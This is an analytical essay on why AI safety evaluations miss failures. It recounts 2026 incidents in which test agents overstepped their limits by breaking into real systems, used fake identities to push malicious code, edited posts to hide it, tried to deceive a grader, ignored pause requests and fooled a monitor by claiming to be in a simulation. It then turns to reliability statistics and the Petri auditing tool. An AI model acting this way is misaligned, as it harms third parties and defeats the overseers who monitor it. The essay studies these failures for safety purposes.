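In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says the behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

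AISI had already tested models for another kind of misaligned behaviour, sabotage of safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models working as coding assistants in an AI company and found no confirmed cases. AISI could infer little from this about what a model might do to strangers during a hacking exercise.

The exercise rested on assumptions that had been reasonable for weaker models. AISI allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess quickly enough. Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI also had no system for watching the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour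 began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI had also assumed that agents would see a legitimate way to solve the challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions led them to believe there was none. The error explains only part of the behaviour, since agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had what they needed.

A set of tests can therefore develop a gap even if no one changes the tests. The exercise had been common practice and became dangerous because the models had improved.

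### A combination that Anthropic had never tested

Anthropic's models reached the internet by accident during exercises built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

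- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. All of them apparently belonged to security companies that scan new packages for danger. It then used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter a real company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third party's system, but stopped when it realised that the system was real.
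- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. The command for doing so did not work, and it eventually broke into a third party's system.

Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these failures. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope. It had already reported milder cases of the tendencies involved, which were recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it ought to stop. But it had not put its models in a situation that brought both out so strongly.

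This kind of gap is hard to close by adding scenarios one at a time. Just 20 yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether the task is solvable or the internet is real, can combine in more than a million ways. Evaluators could test every feature separately and still miss almost all the combinations.

The investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so at only about 1% of its steps.

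The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that its target might be real, but was about as likely to continue as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet. If Anthropic had relied on its first explanation, it might have written a test of whether models can recognise the real internet, which Mythos 5 could have passed while still behaving as it did.

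Before release, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had extra training that rewarded it for accepting that some tasks were impossible. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it more useful. Anthropic released the version without the extra training, and now thinks leaving it out was a mistake. A test with an impossible task and an apparent way out might have shown a clearer difference between the two versions.

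### The swarm at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work on a set of 898 hacking tasks, called ExploitGym, in isolation from the internet and from each other, but they found their own way out. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

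Impossible tasks were again part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. They believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

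One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part. The incident gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AI agents could work together against people's wishes, although nobody designed it to test that.

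Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five things she had got wrong before she started. She had thought a few agents might have broken out separately, or that one had created several helpers. She had assumed that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled, and that the agents wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected them to be willing to make sacrifices for each other, or to try to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained disguised commands, apparently as small trials.

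Cotra made these mistakes even though OpenAI had already published an outline of the incident. Someone writing scenarios before the incident would have had even less to go on. A replication based on her first impression would probably have had a handful of agents and a hidden answer sheet, and left out most of what made the incident alarming.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to learn from a smaller version of the same failure. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June an alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI removed their access, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built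 a new board by a different method. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws before the people leading the response understood what the agents were using them for.

### The new tests

Anthropic turned the incidents into three scenarios in which an AI auditor simulates the model's surroundings. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The sandbox scenario uses ordinary programming jobs that a model cannot finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The third scenario is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

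| Model | Severe action in capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag scenario clearly brings out the behaviour that earlier tests missed in Mythos 5, and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, show it much less often. But Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company, shows it even less often than they do. A fairly low rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model would have avoided such behaviour in July.

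All eight production models that Anthropic tried on the Hugging Face scenario scored 0%. The scenario can detect a model that is willing to attack, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. However, the simulation used simple security flaws and supplied ready-made notes from other agents, whereas the real attack took hundreds of agents several days. Anthropic also tested its own models, while the agents in the real attack ran on OpenAI's. The results suggest that these Claude models would not readily join such an attack, but they are weak evidence of what a thousand of them might start together.

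OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, which the agents in the incident did not have.

AISI built a test for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios, and AISI ran each one five times. Most began with a summary of failed attempts, as if the tested model had been working for hours. The most severe stage in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* is an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project. GPT-6 Astra reached this stage in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, in 0%. Some runs ended while the model was stuck at an earlier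 stage, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

AISI then tested how much its missing prohibition had mattered. It took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra out of bounds and added one line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With that line, attacks reached the most severe stage in 4 of 49 samples, down from 26 of 50. Even so, a model that still ignores the instruction 8% of the time is not safe to leave unsupervised with an internet connection.

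The test also revealed behaviour that AISI had not reported from the July incident. In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. The two older models never asked. So a test based on one failure can uncover others, at least if they are closely related.

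### How simulation affects the figures

These percentages don't estimate how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use, because Anthropic's auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a real task is both impossible and ambiguous about what is allowed.

The models' beliefs about whether they are in a simulation are a harder problem. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of such runs with Mythos 5, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The model was right that nobody real was at risk in these runs, but it was wrong to believe the same in the PyPI incident, where it published its package.

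Suppose a model decides that a test is fake in 60% of runs, and does harm in half of those and in no others. Its measured rate of harm is 30%. If evaluators made the simulation convincing enough that the model called it fake in only 10% of runs, the rate would drop to 5% without any change in the model. But if, 60% of the time, the model also convinced itself that the real internet was fake, it would still do harm there 30% of the time. Evaluators need to know how the model would judge the real internet, which they can't measure directly in a simulation.

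Evaluation awareness can also make the figures too low. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer Claude models improved through better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI thinks awareness of the simulation may have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's high rate, since that model pointed out flaws in the simulation more often than its predecessors did. But some of its reasons look like excuses. It wrote that a string was artificial because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when the string had 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Comparisons between models on the same test are probably more informative than the percentages, but differences in awareness can distort the comparisons too.

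### Whether anyone could have foreseen these strategies

Security experts already knew about the strategies in these incidents. The Claude models in Anthropic's first three incidents used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). People had previously used false identities to attack open-source software. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Someone had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control of the project.

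These were therefore overlooked strategies. If an evaluator had asked a security expert how an agent with internet access might cheat, the expert could well have mentioned fake accounts and malicious packages. OpenAI's case is a little less clear, because its agents found some previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI could not have listed those flaws in advance, but security engineers routinely assume that unknown flaws exist and try to limit the damage from them.

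Like the historical cases, the incidents include only failures that someone noticed, so they give almost no evidence either way about whether AI systems can devise plans beyond human understanding. People found them through unusual traffic, an alert about stolen credentials and searches for known signs of trouble. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour. Such a search could find more overlooked strategies, and perhaps some that people could not have foreseen but whose effects are visible, though it would probably miss a strategy that people could not recognise.

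### Two readings of the summer

On a pessimistic reading, the incidents show that testers miss even strategies they could easily have thought of. If specialists at AISI and two leading AI companies overlooked fake accounts, they have little hope of listing the strategies of a system that plans better than they do. On a more hopeful reading, the process worked, because evaluators found the failures, published them and built tests that were then run on later models, and no catastrophe occurred.

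The pessimistic reading seems right about any single round of testing. The hopeful reading is about repeated rounds, and it holds only if each failure is small enough to recover from. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mythos 5's package happened to reach security scanners rather than, for example, a hospital.

METR's later work on Anthropic gives a similar reason for caution. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had probably been low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, failures will become harder to survive as models improve, even if evaluators keep learning from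 them as well as they do now. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, but its most recent report on the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up research there.

Finding a failure does not ensure that it gets fixed. GPT-6 Astra went further beyond its permitted limits in AISI's test than earlier OpenAI models had, even though OpenAI had by then begun training against such behaviour. New tests also tend to resemble the most recent incident, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may be different.

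Live monitoring could make failures smaller even if nobody predicted them. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

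A monitor can be fooled too. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of Mythos 5's incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half of them.

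## How safety engineers argue about scenarios nobody has listed

Makers of self-driving cars face much the same problem as AI evaluators. They can turn every failure they see into a new test, but they still have to decide when to put a car on the road, knowing it will meet situations nobody has thought of. They have an international standard for this, ISO 21448, and some statistical methods for estimating what their tests have missed.

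### The four kinds of scenario in ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. A camera might work as its designers intended and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. Engineers call this field SOTIF, after the standard's title.

The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead the car to behave hazardously. The examples in this table are invented.

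| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian uses a crossing and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera, as engineers saw on a test drive |
| Unknown | A parade of stilt-walkers, which the car would handle well | The pedestrian with the mirror, before anyone thinks of it |

Engineers try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios by discovering them. They analyse how the sensors and planning software could go wrong, drive long distances, run simulations and collect reports from cars already in use. Once they know about the mirror, they can improve the camera, restrict where the car drives itself, or have it hand control to the driver. If the fix works, the scenario is no longer hazardous. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they turned the incidents of summer 2026 into tests.

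A manufacturer also has to show that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after it has dealt with all known problems, is low enough. It first sets an acceptance criterion. ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives the example of one accident per a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. The manufacturer must then argue that the car is unlikely enough to encounter an unknown hazardous scenario.

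The standard is vague about how to establish this. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) quote its criterion that the likelihood be "sufficiently small" and note that it suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure the size of the hazardous set. They reviewed 159 articles on generating driving scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. The most common approach was to derive scenarios from recorded driving, which produces realistic situations but is poor at producing ones that no recording car has been in.

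### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so engineers who observe one can rule out that p with 95% confidence. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so this p is about 3/n.

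A model that passes 1,000 such tests therefore probably fails less than 0.3% of the time. If customers run it a million times a day, that bound still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, evaluators would need the model to pass three million tests without failing any.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* applies this reasoning to cars. American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

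If the cars do sometimes kill people, measuring how often takes much longer. Estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Developers also update their software, and Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that repeating road tests on this scale for every update would hardly be practical.

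The calculation assumes that the car, the roads and the traffic stay the same. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, accepts that such assumptions are "normally wrong" but still finds the calculation useful. A company with too few miles to support its safety claim even under ideal assumptions certainly has too few in practice.

### Failure rates too low to test

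Aircraft makers have to meet much stricter targets. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Such a strict target is reasonable because a large fleet flies many millions of hours and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long testers would have to wait to see a very rare failure. If a flight-control system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

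Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

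Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why testing improves reliability more and more slowly. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault is harder to find and fixing it helps less. In one command-and-control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to run the system for longer to rule that out.

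Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, that person should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of another 9,000. To expect a billion failure-free hours with 50% probability, an observer must first see a billion.

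Other kinds of evidence have limits. If a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about those methods, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next system will be sufficiently reliable. A mathematical proof can be much stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out.

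AI evaluators have one advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after its summer incidents. If a search of that size found no failures, the 3/n rule could support a failure rate below one in 100 million. That estimate would cover only failures the search could recognise, and would hold only if future use resembled the transcripts.

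### Estimating how much remains unseen

The 3/n rule uses only the number of failures. Evaluators can learn more by sorting what they see into types and counting the types that turn up only once. If there are many, they have probably missed many others.

Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose you have seen n cases drawn at random from the same source, and you treat one of them, chosen at random, as if it were the next to arrive. Its type is new only if it occurs exactly once among the n cases. If f1 types occur exactly once, the chance of choosing such a case is f1/n. This is also a good estimate of the chance that the real next case will be of an unseen type.

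The same result follows from algebra. If type i has probability p_i, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n cases is the sum of n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all types. Dividing by n leaves the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the probability that a new case belongs to a type absent from n − 1 earlier cases. When n is large, the difference between n − 1 and n hardly matters.

In an invented example, evaluators draw 20,000 runs at random from the office assistant's real work and sort them by what the assistant did. They find 600 types of behaviour, 40 of which appear only once. The chance that the next run shows a type they have not seen is about 40/20,000, or 0.2%.

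If customers then run the assistant a million times a day, about 2,000 of those runs will show behaviour that appeared nowhere in the sample. Most of it may be harmless. If one in a thousand of those 2,000 runs is dangerous, there will be two dangerous runs a day, but the formula doesn't give that fraction. It also doesn't distinguish between 2,000 runs that share two new types of behaviour and 2,000 runs that each show a different one.

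### Software testing as a search for species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies the formula to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software to make it crash. He compares this to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the code and whether it causes a crash.

In one experiment, he ran a popular fuzzer on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate was below 1 in a million. No input had caused a crash. Since any crash would have counted as a new species, the chance that the next input would cause one was probably no higher than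 these estimates.

A related formula estimates how many species remain unseen. It divides the square of the number seen exactly once by double the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, 42 paths had occurred twice, which gives 95²/(2 × 42), or about 107 missing paths. But by the end of the week, the fuzzer had found roughly 300 more. The fuzzer uses earlier results to focus on promising inputs, so it does not sample at random. Ecologists also treat the formula as a lower bound.

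The answer also depends on what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from unseen situations to those with too few examples to be reliable. They report that about 95% of the probability lies in situations with fewer than five examples, both for wrist-worn motion sensor data and for records of 275 hospital admissions.

The two 95% figures are weak evidence about machine learning in general, despite their agreement. Pal and colleagues sorted the admissions by detailed diagnosis code, and a diagnosis would have to account for nearly 2% of 275 admissions to appear five times. They also calculated the figures from raw frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate, so unseen situations got a probability of zero. Their more useful result is that splitting the same motion data into finer categories, from 14 to 44 and then 78, increased the share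 with too few examples.

Evaluators of AI agents also have to choose how finely to categorise behaviour. If they count "sends an email" as one type, they will soon have seen nearly every type. If they distinguish emails by recipient, content and purpose, almost every run may contain a new one. They need categories fine enough to separate dangerous from harmless behaviour, which is difficult if they don't yet know what the dangerous behaviour looks like.

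### Heavy tails

Even when testers find and fix many problems, the system may not become much safer. Koopman (2018), an engineer who works on self-driving cars, shows this with two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles.

The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testers see each one about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testers see only about 1,000 of them, or 1%, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

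The second car's risk has a heavy tail, meaning that much of it comes from events that are individually very rare. Koopman warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the car and fixing each failure. Koopman and Wagner add that finding enough of what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios might then cost too much.

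The Good–Turing formula can help testers tell which kind of car they have. Both cars produce about 1,000 surprises during the test. With the first, almost every type of surprise will have occurred several times, so the next one will almost certainly be familiar. With the second, about 990 types will have occurred exactly once, so the next surprise has about a 99% chance of being new. AI evaluators could count types of failure the same way. If nearly every incident is of a new type, turning each one into a test will barely reduce the rate of new incidents.

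### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Evaluators can also use near misses to forecast failures. A language model's answers vary, so a request it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of requests and extrapolate to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

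Suppose, in a made-up example, that the worst of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−6. The tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent often keeps shrinking by about the same proportion with each further tenfold increase. If that pattern held, the worst of 10,000 requests would succeed with probability 10^−4.5, and the worst of 100,000 with probability 10^−3.4, or about once in 2,400 attempts. Evaluators could predict this risk although none of their tests had produced a harmful answer.

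The full method scores each request as −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score often falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

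They tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

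The method worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying data out, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does as an agent. The forecasts rest on only ten scores, so an unusual sample can skew them. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase, because testing against billions of real requests would have cost too much.

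Later researchers have tried to measure or control the tail more directly:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate harmful-answer probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples, by sampling from a deliberately altered, less safe version of the model and correcting for the alteration. With 500 clean samples from the original model, the 3/n rule could only show a rate below 0.6%.
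- *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to train a model until its worst risks become easier to forecast. The training discourages the model from improving the forecast by becoming riskier, but an accurate forecast can still be a forecast of high risk.
- *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulations of ordinary use, which estimate how common a behaviour will be, become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

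### When the system looks for the gap

All these estimates assume that cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another because they use it differently. Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt their requests to the model.

A search for weaknesses violates the assumption more badly than an ordinary change of users does. If a guard checks 300 of a building's 10,000 doors at random and finds them all locked, then by the 3/n rule probably no more than 1% of the doors are unlocked. A visitor who tries one door at random will almost certainly fail to get in. But 1% could still be 100 doors, and a burglar who has all night to try them needs only one. The burglar's chance of success depends on time and skill, and hardly at all on the share of unlocked doors.

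Böhme's estimates have the same limitation, because they apply only to inputs his fuzzer could generate. An attacker who reads the image library's code and builds a file to exploit a mistake isn't drawing inputs at random. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, such as using a fake hand to convince a car that the driver is holding the wheel. That makes sense for a standard concerned with hazards such as fog and pedestrians, which aren't trying to defeat a car's tests. But an AI agent stuck on a task may well look for gaps in its restrictions, as agents did in the summer incidents.

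The statistics are still useful for AI agents. If an agent searches for a way around its restrictions in one run out of a thousand, evaluators who sample several thousand runs under the same conditions will probably see it do so. The estimates fail when the deployed agent has more time, better tools or new information, or when it can tell that it is no longer being tested.

They also fail when agents share what they find. Suppose each run has a one in a million chance of discovering a dangerous strategy, and there are a million runs a day. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one discovery on the first day is about 63%, and there will be one dangerous run a day on average. But if the first agent to find the strategy can post it on a message board, as OpenAI's agents did with their discoveries, thousands of others may use it the same day.

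Sampling can reveal strategies that evaluators overlooked, or even could not have foreseen, as long as they can recognise the danger when they see it. If they could not, they would file the run under a familiar type, such as "uploads an encrypted backup", and the count of types seen once would not include the new strategy.

### What an engineer can still claim

An engineer can make a limited claim and state its conditions, as in "We drew 30,000 runs at random from last month's customer tasks, using this version of the model and these tools, and our graders found no data leaks. For similar tasks, the rate of leaks our graders would recognise is probably below 1 in 10,000." This is useful to a company deciding whether to let the model handle routine work. The company would need new evidence if it gave the model another tool or a much longer task. The claim would also be weak evidence about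 a model that was trying to leak data without being caught.

Koopman and Wagner argue that developers of self-driving cars will have to release them without high statistical confidence in their safety. To compensate, they recommend that developers test as much as is practicable, follow sound engineering methods, and build a safety culture in which nobody uses the promise of later updates to excuse a poor first version. They also recommend starting with small pilots and investigating near misses, which are usually much more common than accidents and so reduce uncertainty faster.

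Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero", because a person at a distance can help a car that encounters something it can't handle. An AI agent could likewise stop and ask a person when it is unsure. This works only if the agent recognizes that it can't handle a situation, is inclined to ask for help, and gets an answer from a person. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra got an automatic reply instead.

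Car companies can also learn from real-world use more safely than AI developers can, because a single crash, however terrible, involves only a few people, and the company can then withdraw its fleet.

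## Test scenarios written by AI

AI models can do much of the work of building and running tests. An AI tester can turn a one-sentence idea into a complete scenario, play every person and computer system in it, and grade the result. An AI model wrote AISI's 100 scenarios for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can therefore try many more ideas in the same time, so they should overlook fewer strategies. It is less clear that AI testers can find strategies that people could not have thought of, because people often still supply the ideas and decide what counts as dangerous.

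### How Petri runs a test

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of testing. An evaluator starts by writing a seed, a short description of a situation and what to look for. A seed for the office assistant might be "Ask the assistant to move the staff database to a new server, and see whether it copies salaries anywhere it shouldn't."

An AI model called the auditor reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes instructions for the model being tested, called the target, invents tools such as a file browser and an email account, and sends the first request. The tools don't exist, so when the target tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents and returns them as if they came from a computer.

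This lets the auditor respond to things nobody planned for. If the assistant decides to email the finance department, the auditor can write a reply from finance. In a test built by hand, the evaluators would have to think of the finance department in advance.

If the assistant refuses a request, the auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and ask in a different way, and the assistant will have no memory of the first attempt. The auditor can write the opening words of the assistant's reply, too, and let the assistant continue from there.

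After the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and power-seeking. People then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In an early trial, some models that found evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional company's files tried to report it to outsiders. Some did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

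Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes using another model to check each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and send back any that look implausible for rewriting. Together with more realistic seeds, this cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. A model that misses an opportunity will pass the test without showing what it would have done.

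### Who writes the seeds

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 seeds written by people. It later added 70 more, for a total of 181. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, and three judge models scored every transcript, so each tested model received 1,086 sets of scores based on the same 181 ideas.

Anthropic uses longer lists of scenarios for its own models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of its method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. Judges score the sessions on roughly 30 qualities. Anthropic still relies on this kind of audit. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than the Opus model used for comparison.

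Petri's seed writers get ideas from real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues, and they try to include behaviours that may matter only for more capable models. They test rough drafts on a few models and drop the drafts that seem unlikely to reveal anything. Anthropic recommends sometimes including older models in these tests, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they misbehave more readily.

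Running trials is a sensible way to check that a scenario works, but it may favour strategies that weaker models already use. A scenario that only a much better planner would see how to exploit would appear not to work in every trial, and its author might discard it.

A long list of test scenarios can also miss combinations of familiar features, as Anthropic's did before the incidents of summer 2026. An AI auditor could easily have built the missing cybersecurity exercise if someone had asked for it.

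### Many scenarios for one behaviour

Petri is meant for exploring what a model might do. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring how often a model does one particular thing. The evaluator describes a behaviour instead of a situation, and AI models do the rest in four stages:

1. One model studies the description, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how the behaviour might show itself.
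2. A model then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, including the user, the target's instructions and the available tools.
3. Another model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and making up the results of any tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

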